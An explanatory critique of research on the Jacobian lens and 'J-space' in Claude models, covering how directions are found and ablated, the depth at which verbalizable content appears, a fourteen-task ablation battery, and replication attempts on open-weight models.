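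The layers in which Tsvilodub and colleagues found their units depended on the stories they used for the search. In Qwen 2.5 models, units selected with belief stories were mostly in the middle to late layers, while those selected with stories about communication were concentrated in the last layers. Removing units did more harm than the control only when they had been selected with belief stories or economic games, so the evidence for a causal role is stronger for the middle to late layers. But Tsvilodub and colleagues removed each set from all its layers at once and never compared the damage layer by layer. Wu and colleagues' results don't narrow down the region either, because they selected the same proportion of sensitive weights from every matrix, so their selection was bound to span the whole network.

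## Which directions to remove, and at which depths they carry content

Zeroing a head or an MLP block deletes everything it writes. Projection ablation can be more selective, because the residual stream at a single position holds many concepts at once. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence about the painting and evaluated 3² − 2 without writing it out, its vectors at one token of *crookedly* carried the arithmetic and, in the last layers, the ending of the word. Switching off a whole layer there could disrupt both. Ablating the direction for *nine* removes one intermediate result, the value of 3², and all the later blocks still run on the rest of the vector.

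The direction has to fit the concept, though. AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed single entries of the residual stream. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, points out that a model usually spreads a concept over many activations and that a single neuron may take part in several unrelated computations. Zeroing one entry therefore tends to remove a little of many concepts. A direction that combines thousands of entries can come closer to capturing a single concept.

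### Three ways to find a direction

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to average the vectors from examples that involve the concept, then subtract the average vector for examples that don't. For example, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic recorded the vector just before Claude answered "Tell me about [concept]", then subtracted the average vector for 100 other concepts.

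A second method is to train a probe, usually a linear classifier that uses the model's vectors to separate, say, Spanish text from other text. The classifier's weights give the direction. The third is to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This requires no labelled examples, but training takes a lot of compute, and researchers must then work out what each direction represents.

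A difference of averages can pick up anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. A probe, like any other method of reading the internal state, may decode a property that the model does not use.

In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg used a method called amnesic probing to test whether BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, uses the linguistic properties that can be decoded from it. They trained a linear classifier to recognise a property, such as a word's part of speech, and projected out the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers trained on what remained until no linear classifier could recognise the property. They also removed properties at intermediate layers and checked whether later layers recovered them. How accurately a classifier could decode a property was a poor guide to how much removing it hurt BERT's word predictions.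 The same caution applies to any direction that researchers find by decoding, including in newer models.

### The Jacobian lens, step by step

Gurnee and colleagues instead looked for directions that affect what the model says. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from a small change to the residual stream at layer l and position t. This changes the final vectors at the same position and at later positions t′. For very small changes the relationship is linear, so a matrix can describe it. The matrix, called the Jacobian, has one entry for every pair of a number at layer l and a number in the final vector. The lens uses its average:

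Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t over prompts and over positions t′ ≥ t

The average covers 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. In a single prompt, a change along the direction for *spider* might mainly raise the score of *eight*, because the question is about legs. Averaging over unrelated texts leaves the general tendency to say *spider*. (For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the effect on the vector before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes made the results noisier.)

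The next step connects the matrix to words. Each token has a row u in the unembedding matrix W_U, and the dot product of u with the final vector gives the token's score. Multiplying u by Jₗ gives the token's J-lens vector at layer l:

v = u Jₗ

The tokens' J-lens vectors are the rows of W_U Jₗ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes v as the direction in which a small step raises the token's score fastest, averaged over contexts. Its supplement explains the computation, which first folds the linear part of the final normalization into u.

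Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. On average, raising the first by 1 at layer l raises the final two numbers by 0.5 and 1, and raising the second by 1 raises them by 0 and 2. If the score of *spider* is the sum of the two final numbers, u is (1, 1) and

v = (0.5 + 1, 0 + 2) = (1.5, 2)

Scaled to length 1, this is (0.6, 0.8). The logit lens leaves out Jₗ and uses u itself, as if the remaining layers changed nothing, so its direction would be about (0.71, 0.71).

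To read a vector with the J-lens, researchers multiply it by Jₗ, apply the model's normalization and unembedding, and rank the tokens by score. On a question with the unstated intermediate step Mars and the answer red, the J-lens's top token in Sonnet 4.5 was first *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*. The tuned lens, which uses a linear map trained at each layer to match the model's final prediction, already ranked *red* highest at 38% of depth.

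*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, offers an explanation. A map fitted to final outputs learns whatever usually follows from a concept, including results that later layers have not computed yet. A Jacobian describes the effect of a change too small to trigger that later processing, so it stays closer to what the vector contains at that layer.

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so *blackmail* appears in it as the fragment *black*. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the vectors from passages that stop just before it, subtracted the average for all the other words, and multiplied the result by an inverse covariance matrix, which reduces the weight of directions in which the vectors vary a lot. This lens identified *blackmail* as a whole word, but it sometimes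 skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

### The J-space and its share of the vector

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so weighted sums of J-lens vectors can produce any vector in it. To single out a meaningful part, Gurnee and colleagues limit each sum to a few J-lens vectors, typically up to 25, with nonnegative weights. The J-space is the set of vectors these restricted sums can produce.

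In two dimensions, suppose the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and a sum may use only one of them. The J-space then consists of three rays from the origin. The vector (1, 1) lies on none of them. Its J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12), and the remainder is (0.16, −0.12).

*J-Space* estimates how many J-lens vectors are active at once by adding them one at a time until the next vector improves the reconstruction less than a random direction would. The median was near zero in the first third of the network and about 25 in the middle layers. With that many vectors, the J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. The paper notes that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up 10% of the dimensions.

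Most of the residual stream therefore carries something else. The researchers checked which of the directions found by a sparse autoencoder aligned with a small number of J-lens vectors. The share that aligned, excluding directions that only promote the next token, peaked at about 15%. The directions that did not align mostly handle syntax and bookkeeping. For example, one responds to the loop variable in a program that counts down, and another responds to the first digit of a page range in a citation.

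Removing a concept's J-lens vector can leave much of the concept's representation in place. Gurnee and colleagues split directions computed from differences of averages into a J-space component and a remainder, and the J-space component held a median of only 6–7% of the variance. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* also predicts that such ablations will remove only a fraction of a concept, because the averaged Jacobian gives a noisy estimate of its direction. If an ability survives the ablation, the model may still be using the part of the representation that remains.

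### Comparing the lenses by ablation

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept, including multi-hop questions, arithmetic with several operations, rhymes and misspelled words. The J-lens ranked the intermediate concept highest on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions.

The researchers then removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after. On multi-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction caused about twice as much divergence as removing either of the others. (The paper describes the ablation in one place as acting at a single token position and in another as acting at all of them.)

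The description of the test includes no adjustment for how much of the vector each ablation removed, so part of the difference could come from the size of the change. This objection applies less to the researchers' swaps of one concept for another, because a swap succeeds only if the model gives the one answer that fits the new concept. Swaps along J-lens vectors succeeded more often than swaps along the other two lenses' directions.

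The ranking reverses when the methods are tested on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens predicted it best at every depth, and the J-lens worst. The directions that best predict the output therefore differ from those whose removal changes it most, which is similar to what Elazar and colleagues had found with probes.

Much of the J-lens's advantage in finding intermediate concepts comes from including effects on later tokens. According to the review, versions restricted to the current token were only slightly better than the logit lens on these tests. In the review's example, a model recalls *basketball* as soon as it reaches the end of the name *Michael Jordan*. The word is unlikely to come next but could well come later, so its direction affects later predictions more than the next one.

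All these results are from Claude models, and the evidence from smaller models is mixed. *J-Lens*, a forum post, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, even though the implementation passed two correctness checks. *JLence*, an independent re-implementation on Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, was more successful. One prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9b, *Paris* topped the J-lens ranking at layer 25, while the logit lens showed only noise until layer 31.

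### Three ranges of depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Every layer has J-lens vectors, but the vectors may not carry meaningful content at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues used several measures to find out where they do in Sonnet 4.5.

They first calculated how similar each token's J-lens vector is to every other token's at each layer. They then compared these similarities between layers using centered kernel alignment, which gives two layers a high score if the same pairs of tokens have similar vectors in both, even if all the vectors have rotated together. The layers formed three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle block and a small block at the end.

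Other measures used the scores the lens gives to tokens when the model reads text. One was excess kurtosis, which is zero when the scores follow a bell curve and high when a few tokens score far above the rest. It was near zero in the first third of the network, where the lens hardly singled out any token. The researchers also checked how often the top token at one position stayed on top at nearby positions, compared with positions in shuffled order. Persistence suggests a topic or a held thought, which lasts longer than information about a single token.

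| Measure | Before about 38% | About 38% to 92% | After about 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between layers | First block | Long middle block | Small last block |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence across tokens | Near chance | High | Falls back towards chance |
| Agreement with the next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Dimensions the J-lens vectors cover | Few | Most | More still |

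Gurnee and colleagues call the middle range the workspace layers. The term comes from global workspace theory, the idea that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once. In the last few layers, the J-lens vectors mainly represent the word the model is about to produce.

The boundaries are approximate. The researchers sampled only 25 layers, so neighbouring measurements are about four percentage points apart, and the first boundary could be anywhere between 33% and 38%. They acknowledge that this spacing makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually. *JLence* found a similar three-stage curve in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma-2-9b, but only for agreement with the next token.

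All five measures also rely on the same lens, so if it failed in early layers, they could all show a boundary that isn't in the model.

### A test with ambiguous words

The researchers therefore looked for a sign of the first boundary that doesn't depend on the lens. They gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a blend of two country names. If e_A and e_B are the vectors with which the two names enter the network, the blend is

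(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences and increased α from 0 to 1. At every layer, they measured where the resulting vector h lay on the line between the vectors h_B and h_A that the pure names produce:

share = (h − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

Suppose A is France, B is China and α is 0.4. The share is about 0.4 if a layer passes on the mixture and near 0 if it resolves the mixture to China. In early layers, the share rose smoothly with α. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at a certain value of α.

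An average near 0.5 could also come from sentences that lean strongly one way or the other. For each pair, the researchers examined the sentences separately at the most ambiguous blend. In early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. Around halfway through the network, the part of the vector in the J-space had mostly settled on one country or the other, while many shares for the remainder were still near 0.5. The remainder split the same way somewhat later.

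The first measurement does not use the lens, so a failure of the lens can't explain its result. It is good evidence that the network's processing changes about a third of the way through. However, the change is gradual and starts before the workspace layers. The increase in α needed to move the share from 10% to 90% fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of depth. The experiment also covers only the identity of a country. It shows when the model settles on one reading of a blended word, but not whether earlier layers hold other content that the model could put into words.

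The model's weights provide another clue that doesn't depend on the lens. Around the start of the workspace layers, the output directions of MLP neurons connect somewhat more strongly with the next layer's attention weights, but the connection drops back soon afterwards.

### Why the early third may look empty

One explanation is that the early layers lack such content. They may handle low-level tasks such as parsing, and abstract concepts may need several layers to form. The logit lens and the tuned lens don't produce meaningful readings there either. The tuned lens predicts the next token better than the logit lens in these layers, but almost entirely because of a constant it adds regardless of the input.

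Alternatively, the content may be there in a form that the J-lens misses. For an early layer, the averaged Jacobian summarises most of the network in one linear map, and averaging can cancel real effects. Suppose a direction raises the score of *money* by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the J-lens shows no link, but removing the direction could change the prediction in every context.

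*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) gives this explanation some theoretical support. It shows that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer, keep roughly the same effect across token positions and act consistently across contexts. Information about a particular word in early layers might well lack these properties and still be needed in later layers. Ostrow checked the analysis on a toy transformer and an idealised statistical predictor, not on a large language model.

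The early layers do carry some content. In the experiment with country names, unambiguous names began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers. When *JLence* ran the Eiffel Tower prompt on Qwen2.5-1.5B, *France* ranked first at layer 6 of about 28, or 21% of depth, although the prompt doesn't mention France. This is a single prompt in a small model, but it suggests that inferred content can appear before 38% of depth.

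Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open. The similarity between layers doesn't settle it, because the early layers would form a separate block under either explanation. An ablation based on the J-lens can map only the depths where the lens works, so if removing J-lens vectors at 20% of depth causes no loss, that is weak evidence that nothing important happens there. But skipping the first layers disables almost every ability, and Geva and colleagues found that early MLP blocks add facts about a name.

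### Removing several directions in turn or together

To suppress the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues select the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position and set the residual stream's projection on each to zero. There can be more than one way to do this because J-lens vectors generally aren't at right angles to one another, and those for related words are likely to point in similar directions.

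Take h = (1, 1) and the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first leaves (0, 1). This has a projection of 0.8 on the second direction, so the next step subtracts 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64) and leaves (−0.48, 0.36). The second projection is now zero, but the first has come back with a negative sign. Joint removal takes away everything that any combination of the directions can produce. If V is the matrix with the directions as its columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the formula is

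h′ = h − VV⁺h

The two directions here span the whole plane, so joint removal leaves nothing.

| Removal from (1, 1) | Result | Projection on (1, 0) | Projection on (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), then (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.48, 0.36) | −0.48 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8), then (1, 0) | (0, −0.12) | 0 | −0.10 |
| Both original projections subtracted at once | (−0.84, −0.12) | −0.84 | −0.60 |
| Joint removal | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

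Only joint removal eliminates both projections. The other methods can leave a reversed version of a concept in the residual stream, and later layers may respond to it, so some of the damage could come from what the ablation added. This problem hardly arises in amnesic probing, which trains each new classifier on vectors that no longer contain the earlier directions, so the new direction is at right angles to them.

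In describing the ablation, Gurnee and colleagues don't specify which method they used. Their formal definition of the J-space suggests joint removal, because it describes the remainder used in their interventions as the vector minus its projection onto the whole space spanned by the selected J-lens vectors. But the ablation selects its ten vectors by a different rule, so the definition may not apply to it.

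Anthropic describes its released code, *jacobian-lens*, as an implementation of the "core methods". The documentation explains how to fit the lens, apply it and display the results, but gives no procedure for ablation. *JLence* removes the selected vectors jointly, and its ablations had no selective effect on reasoning in models with up to 9 billion parameters. It attributes this mainly to the size of the models, though it may also have removed a different amount of the residual stream than Anthropic did.

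## Suppressing verbalizable directions across fourteen tasks

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested the model on fourteen tasks. It could still choose among listed answers, judge the tone of a text and copy a fact out of a passage. It became much worse at multi-hop questions, translation and writing sonnets. They take this as evidence that the J-space carries the model's silent reasoning. But the tasks the model could still do are also those where the answer is in the prompt or comes from a short list of labels, which makes the result harder to interpret.

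### What the ablation removes and what it spares

The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position in every layer of a chosen range. However, they kept the vector for any token that was among the ten most likely in a run of the intact model, because removing it could prevent the model from writing an answer it had already computed.

When Sonnet calculates 3² − 2 while copying the sentence about the painting, *nine* and *seven* are active, but neither is likely to be the next word, so the ablation can remove both. If the model instead writes out "3² = 9", the 9 is a likely next token just before it appears, so the exception applies and the ablation spares it there.

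Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the ablation as deleting the J-space entirely, which overstates it. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position, and the ablation removes at most ten. Those ten may have similar meanings. In another experiment, after the model had read only *shark* at the start of a list of animals, the J-lens showed *whale*, *fish*, *swimming*, *submarine* and *ocean*. Removing the vectors for ten such words may eliminate one idea thoroughly and leave a weaker one in place. There may be few other ideas present, though. When the list consisted of unrelated words, only one or two of the words the model had read were among the J-lens's top 25 at a single layer.

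The researchers used three ablation settings, light, medium and heavy, which cover different ranges of layers. As a control, they removed random directions over the medium range.

They first checked that the ablation removes something the model needs, using 50 two-hop questions such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The intact model answered nearly all of them correctly. Accuracy fell significantly under ablation and came close to zero under the heavy setting.

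As with single directions, removing ten random ones changes the vector much less than removing ten chosen for being strongly active. Unless the experimenter scales up the random removal to match, it tests whether removing any ten directions would have the same effect, but not whether any change of the same size would.

### Predictions in ordinary text

The researchers also ran the ablation on documents similar to those used in pre-training and counted how often the ablated model's most likely next token matched the intact model's. At most positions, the ablation disturbed the prediction substantially less than it did on multi-hop questions.

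High agreement is limited evidence that the model still works normally. A model can predict much of ordinary text from grammar and the neighbouring words. For example, it can complete "on the other" with *hand* without knowing what the document is about. An ability that matters at one position in fifty could disappear and barely change the average agreement.

The positions where the prediction did change are more informative. In one example, the next word depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model had to infer the botanist from the name and then the country from the botanist, much as it has to infer a spider from webs. With the J-lens vectors removed, it still wrote a plausible continuation, but one based on what usually follows in such a text rather than on this particular name.

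In the other three examples, the prediction depended on the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a quoted speech, and whether a passage treated an imaging technique as a diagnostic tool or as physics. The ablated vectors often corresponded to words related to the missing context. These examples show what kind of failure can occur, but not how common it is, because the researchers selected them.

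### Results on the fourteen tasks

The battery combines public benchmarks with tests the researchers wrote. They report each score relative to that of intact Sonnet 4.5 and use intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, as a reference.

| Task | What the model has to produce | Result under ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | One of the listed options | At or near the intact score |
| SQuAD | A phrase from a given passage | At or near the intact score |
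| Odd-one-out | One of the listed items | At or near the intact score |
| Sentiment | A label for the tone of a text | At or near the intact score |
| CoLA | A judgement of whether a sentence is acceptable | At or near the intact score |
| Multi-hop questions | A fact reached through an unstated one | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| TriviaQA | A fact | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Analogies | The missing term | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
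| Translation | The text in another language | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Summarization | A shorter version of a text | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Caesar cipher | The decoded message | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Sonnets | A poem | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| GSM8K with written steps | A worked solution | Much more robust than direct answers |
| GSM8K answered directly | A number | More affected than worked solutions |

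(A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet.)

The first five scores held up even under the heavy setting. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that without its J-space, the model can still parse and classify text and extract phrases from it. In their view, it loses the ability to form an abstract picture of the context and write something that depends on that picture.

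The two versions of GSM8K give the cleanest comparison because they use the same problems. The researchers attribute the difference to the model writing out its steps, which records the intermediate results in the text and leaves less to hold in its J-space. The exception for likely next tokens also contributes, because it protects a number the model is about to write but not one it uses without writing. Without the exception, the ablation might damage the written solutions much more.

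The result also suggests that the ablation does not simply ruin any long piece of writing, because worked solutions, which are long and have to be exact, held up better than answers given as a single number. By contrast, written solutions suffered most when Nepal and colleagues removed a critical layer. Removing a layer can disrupt the model's choice of digit, which the J-space ablation is designed to leave alone.

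The objection still partly applies to sonnets, summaries and translations. In a separate experiment on descriptions of experience, the researchers found that removing more than ten directions, or removing them in later layers, tended to make Sonnet's responses incoherent. If some settings in the battery also made responses incoherent, part of the loss on these writing tasks would come from that incoherence rather than from missing ideas.

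None of the fourteen tasks is a dedicated test of coding or theory of mind, so the battery gives no direct evidence about either.

### Reasoning or supplying an answer

The five tasks that survived have something in common besides requiring little silent reasoning. In MMLU, SQuAD and odd-one-out, the answer is in the prompt. In the other two, it is one of a few labels. SQuAD does make the model write its answer, but the model can copy it. In the seven tasks that fell below Haiku, the model has to supply words that the prompt doesn't give it. (A summary can reuse words from the original, but the model still has to choose and combine them.)

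Odd-one-out and analogies both involve how words are related, but of the two, only the analogy score collapsed when verbalizable directions were suppressed. To complete "hand is to glove as foot is to", the model must register what a glove does for a hand and then supply a new word. To pick the odd one out of *apple*, *pear*, *hammer* and *plum*, it only has to choose from the words given. This suggests that the suppression interferes with supplying the answer. However, the model could also pick *hammer* without representing the category of fruit, because the word's vector is unlike the other three.

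MMLU includes school mathematics and logical fallacies, and some of its questions presumably take more than one step. If the model needs its J-space to take those steps without writing them out, suppressing it should lower accuracy on those questions even when the options are listed. A small loss in a few subjects might not show in the average, so scores by subject would be a better test.

The most direct way to separate the two explanations would be to ask the same questions in both formats. If the ablated model still failed the spider question when choosing between 6, 8 and 10, missing reasoning would be the better explanation. If it succeeded, the original failure would have more to do with producing the answer.

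### Why trivia fails if simple facts are safe

Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things a language model does without its J-space, and the paper gives one-step factual recall as an example of an automatic task. Yet ablated Sonnet did worse than intact Haiku on TriviaQA, which requires the model to recall facts and write them down. The surviving abilities that Anthropic reports include answering multiple-choice questions and extracting facts from passages, neither of which requires producing a fact from memory.

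Recognizing an answer is easier than producing it, as Wen and colleagues found when they asked their pruned model about the Azores, and this could explain why the MMLU and TriviaQA results differ here. However, Nepal and colleagues found no later layer that was critical for producing trivia answers, although they removed a single layer rather than ten directions at every layer in a range.

Some trivia questions also take more than one step. To answer "Which river flows through the capital of Austria?", the model must identify Vienna before it can answer *the Danube*. If the losses occurred mainly on questions like this, the claim that suppression leaves simple recall intact could still be true. Sorting the TriviaQA questions by number of steps would test this.

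But the ablation could also remove a fact that takes only one step to recall. For example, when a model recalls *basketball* at the end of the name *Michael Jordan*, the word is unlikely to come next, so the exception for likely next tokens doesn't protect it. The ablation could then delete it before attention carries it to the end of the prompt. *Basketball* is a likely next token there and therefore exempt, but little of it may remain.

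If so, simple recall does use the J-space, and MMLU scores don't fall much because the options give the model another chance to find the answer. The battery's results support the claim that a model can recognize or copy a fact with its J-space suppressed, but not the broader claim that recalling a simple fact is unaffected.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be obvious which tasks need the J-space. They suggest that independence from it could serve as a working definition of what is automatic for a language model. But automatic tasks would then survive the ablation by definition, so the finding that they do would no longer test the theory. A test would require predicting in advance whether a task needs the J-space, and they say they can't yet do this for an arbitrary task.

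### Why the three strengths don't make a depth map

The three settings differ in how much they remove as well as in which layers they cover. The ablation deletes up to ten directions at each position in every layer in its range, so doubling the number of layers doubles the maximum number of deletions. Any extra loss under a stronger setting could therefore come from the additional deletions rather than from the particular layers added.

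Self-repair makes the comparison even less reliable. Suppose the model forms *spider* at 45% of depth and uses it at 75%. An ablation from 40% to 55% deletes it, but a layer at 60% might recompute it from the words about spinning webs, so the model still answers correctly. An ablation from 40% to 70% deletes the second copy too, and the model fails. The extra failures would suggest that the model does the first step of the question between 55% and 70%, although it normally does it at 45%.

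Moving a fixed-width range of layers through the network, as Geva and colleagues did when they blocked attention, would separate the effect of depth from the effect of the number of layers. The amount removed would still vary, because J-lens vectors make up a different share of the residual stream at different layers. The experimenter would also have to match the length of the vector removed at each depth, or at least compare each removal with a control of the same size.

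Tasks whose scores stayed normal are no easier to assign to particular layers. The ablation removes only the J-space content from the residual stream, and the attention and MLP blocks in the ablated layers keep running, so MMLU questions may still depend heavily on those layers through other directions. A normal score shows that the model could do without the deleted content, but it is little evidence of the depth at which the model finds the answer.

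### Descriptions of experience

In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to narrate its stream of consciousness while they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions between 38% and 54% of depth, roughly the first third of the workspace layers. The model usually responds to this request as though it has sensations and feelings. With the directions removed, it still wrote fluently about its own processing, but in a detached, mechanical style.

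The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 make three yes-or-no judgements about each response and averaged them into a score for experiential language. The ablation greatly lowered this score in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The drop was smaller when the researchers asked direct questions, such as "What's it like to be you, right now?", after an earlier turn had encouraged the model to speak candidly.

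The controls were stricter than ablating random directions. At every layer and token position, they changed the residual stream by the same amount as the J-space ablation did. Some controls drew on a collection of the model's own vectors from unrelated text and weakened the one or ten directions most closely aligned with the current vector. In one version, the researchers first removed the main J-lens components from the collected vectors. Other controls used directions from a sparse autoencoder, and one set left out the directions most closely tied to a few J-lens vectors. In the stream-of-consciousness test, the matched controls left the score near its normal level, so the size of the change can't explain the flat style.

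The effect extended to the model's descriptions of other people. The researchers asked it to describe someone who has just opened a letter from a person they haven't heard from in years, and someone waiting by the phone for news they dread. With the ablation, the responses were still detailed but read like logs of events. In a story-writing test, the ablation reduced experiential language, while story quality, as graded by Opus 4.6, fell only modestly.

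This is the closest the ablation experiments come to social reasoning, but it doesn't test theory of mind. A model can be right or wrong about where a person will look for their keys, regardless of how vividly it describes that person's dread.

The change in style also has a simpler possible explanation. During the intact model's narrations, *thinking* was among the J-lens's top ten tokens at 58% of the layer-position combinations examined, *thoughts* at 23%, *feeling* at 17% and *conscious* at 7%. The J-lens vector for *feeling* also promotes that word at later positions, so deleting the vector at one position could make the word less likely later, whether or not the model has any internal state that the word describes.

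Matched controls don't rule this out, because they remove directions that aren't tied to those words. A better control would apply the same ablation while the model explains how to bake bread, and count words such as *flour* and *oven*. If those words also became rarer, the flat descriptions of experience would be one case of a general loss of topic-related vocabulary.

The depth of the effect is also hard to interpret. Removing directions at 38–54% depth was enough to flatten the descriptions, but the researchers couldn't fairly compare this with later layers because responses tended to become incoherent there. In Haiku 4.5, responses became incoherent before their style changed at all.

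### Disabling the heads that carry J-space content

The researchers also studied the attention heads that copy J-space content from one token position to another. Using only the model's weights, they measured how strongly each head in the workspace layers amplifies J-lens vectors and how recognizable each vector remains after copying. They selected the top 1% of these heads by the two measures, and most of those selected were in the first half of the workspace layers.

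They then zeroed the output of these heads at every token position. For comparison, they zeroed five random sets of heads, each with the same number in each layer.

| Measure | J-space heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that remained, at the most affected middle layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the likeliest next token changed | 5% | 2% |

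In another test, the researchers inserted a J-lens vector while the model read a question asking whether it had noticed an implanted thought. The intact model named the inserted concept 54% of the time, compared with 9% when the selected heads were disabled. Disabling random heads did not lower the rate. The selected heads also accounted for roughly a third of the drop in experiential language caused by the J-space ablation.

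This is useful support because the intervention is different. Zeroing a head can reduce how much of the vectors for *thinking* or *feeling* reaches later positions, but it doesn't directly delete them. However, the researchers chose the heads by how well those heads transmit J-lens vectors, so the evidence still depends partly on the lens. They also disabled the heads together, so the test shows the importance of the set but not of any particular layer.

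### What the invited commentators add

Anthropic asked experts in neuroscience, philosophy and language-model interpretability to comment on the research. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents their responses as independent perspectives. The experts include the cognitive neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the global neuronal workspace model with the molecular neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux. That model inspired much of the research on Claude.

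In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion in late May and early June with Jack Lindsey, one of the senior researchers on Anthropic's paper. Anthropic was still revising the research and the paper before publication, partly in response to their questions and comments. They set passages about findings that came after their first draft in a different typeface.

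This exchange let the theory's originators ask for harder tests. Their commentary is not an independent replication, because the work builds on their theory and they helped shape it. They are well placed to judge whether the results resemble a global workspace, but only new experiments can show whether the same ablation would spare and impair the same tasks in another model.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, also written by invitation, predicts that deleting a J-lens vector will remove only a fraction of a concept. If so, in the five tasks that survived the ablation, the model may have answered using what remained of the concepts that the experimenters tried to delete. This is less of a concern for the tasks that failed, because the fraction removed was evidently enough to impair them.

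### Attempts on open-weight models

Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outside researchers have tested the method on other models. Most of their work since July 2026 concerns what they can read with the lens. Neuronpedia (2026), an online platform for exploring language model internals, demonstrates the spider question on a Qwen model that answers without writing any reasoning. The Hugging Face article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

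*An exploration of the J-lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the lens's geometry across the layers of another model. Its findings match the broad structure in Anthropic's models, including a separate early block of layers. The post also examines which directions the lens reads from at each layer, whereas Anthropic's comparison covered only the directions the lens produces in the output. The findings support the claim that the lens behaves differently at different depths, but the post doesn't test how removing J-space content affects any ability.

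The J-lens did much worse on GPT-2. In *J-Lens*, even the best configuration for the 124-million-parameter version had a median rank of about 400, where 1 is best, while the logit lens had ranks in the single or low double digits. In the 355-million-parameter version, the J-lens beat the logit lens on one measure at only one of 23 layers, and by a negligible margin.

The J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token in Claude, so poor next-token prediction alone would not contradict Anthropic's results. Its failure on later tokens is more serious because the J-lens accounts for effects on later tokens. In the larger GPT-2, its disadvantage grew the further ahead it predicted. If the lens can't find meaningful directions in a model, removing the ones it does find doesn't fairly test whether that model has a workspace.

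*JLence*, the independent re-implementation on Qwen and Gemma models, also tested ablation. It selected the active directions separately for each input, removed them while the model generated text, and compared the result with a random control. It found no selective effect on reasoning. The models may have been too small to show one, which would be consistent with Anthropic's result on Haiku 4.5, where coherence failed before the descriptions of experience changed. Running the same fourteen tasks on small and large models from one open-weight family, with the amount removed held equal, would show whether size or a difference in method explains the missing effect.

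## Removing or swapping one concept at a chosen depth

Suppressing ten directions at once over a wide range of layers shows which tasks the model does worse on, but little about which layers matter. If experimenters change a single concept instead, they know exactly what the model has lost and can compare the effect at different ranges of layers.

### Naming a concept and avoiding it

The clearest contrast by depth comes from an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues had the model either name a concept or avoid mentioning it. The J-lens vectors in earlier layers were necessary for avoiding the concept but not for naming it, which required the J-lens vectors in late layers.

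A likely reason is that avoiding a word requires its concept to be active at an earlier layer than saying it does. Suppose a riddle describes a spider without using the word. To name the animal, the model only needs *spider* to be active shortly before it answers, so if an experimenter deletes the concept early on, later layers can still recompute it from the description (self-repair). To avoid the word, the model needs *spider* to be active early enough for the remaining layers to steer the output towards something else, and a concept recomputed near the end may come too late.

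This is better evidence about depth than the three ablation settings, because the same kind of removal has different effects in different layers. It still falls short of a double dissociation. A model that can't say a word will also avoid it, so the late ablation could hardly have harmed avoidance.

### Exchanging one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues also replaced one concept with another, as they had done to compare the lenses. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of the source concept and the target concept. Multiplying the residual-stream vector h by the pseudoinverse V⁺ gives two coordinates, c, which state how much of each J-lens vector h contains. The coordinate swap exchanges them:

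h′ = h + αV(σ(c) − c)

Here σ reverses the order of the two coordinates and α sets the strength, normally 1.

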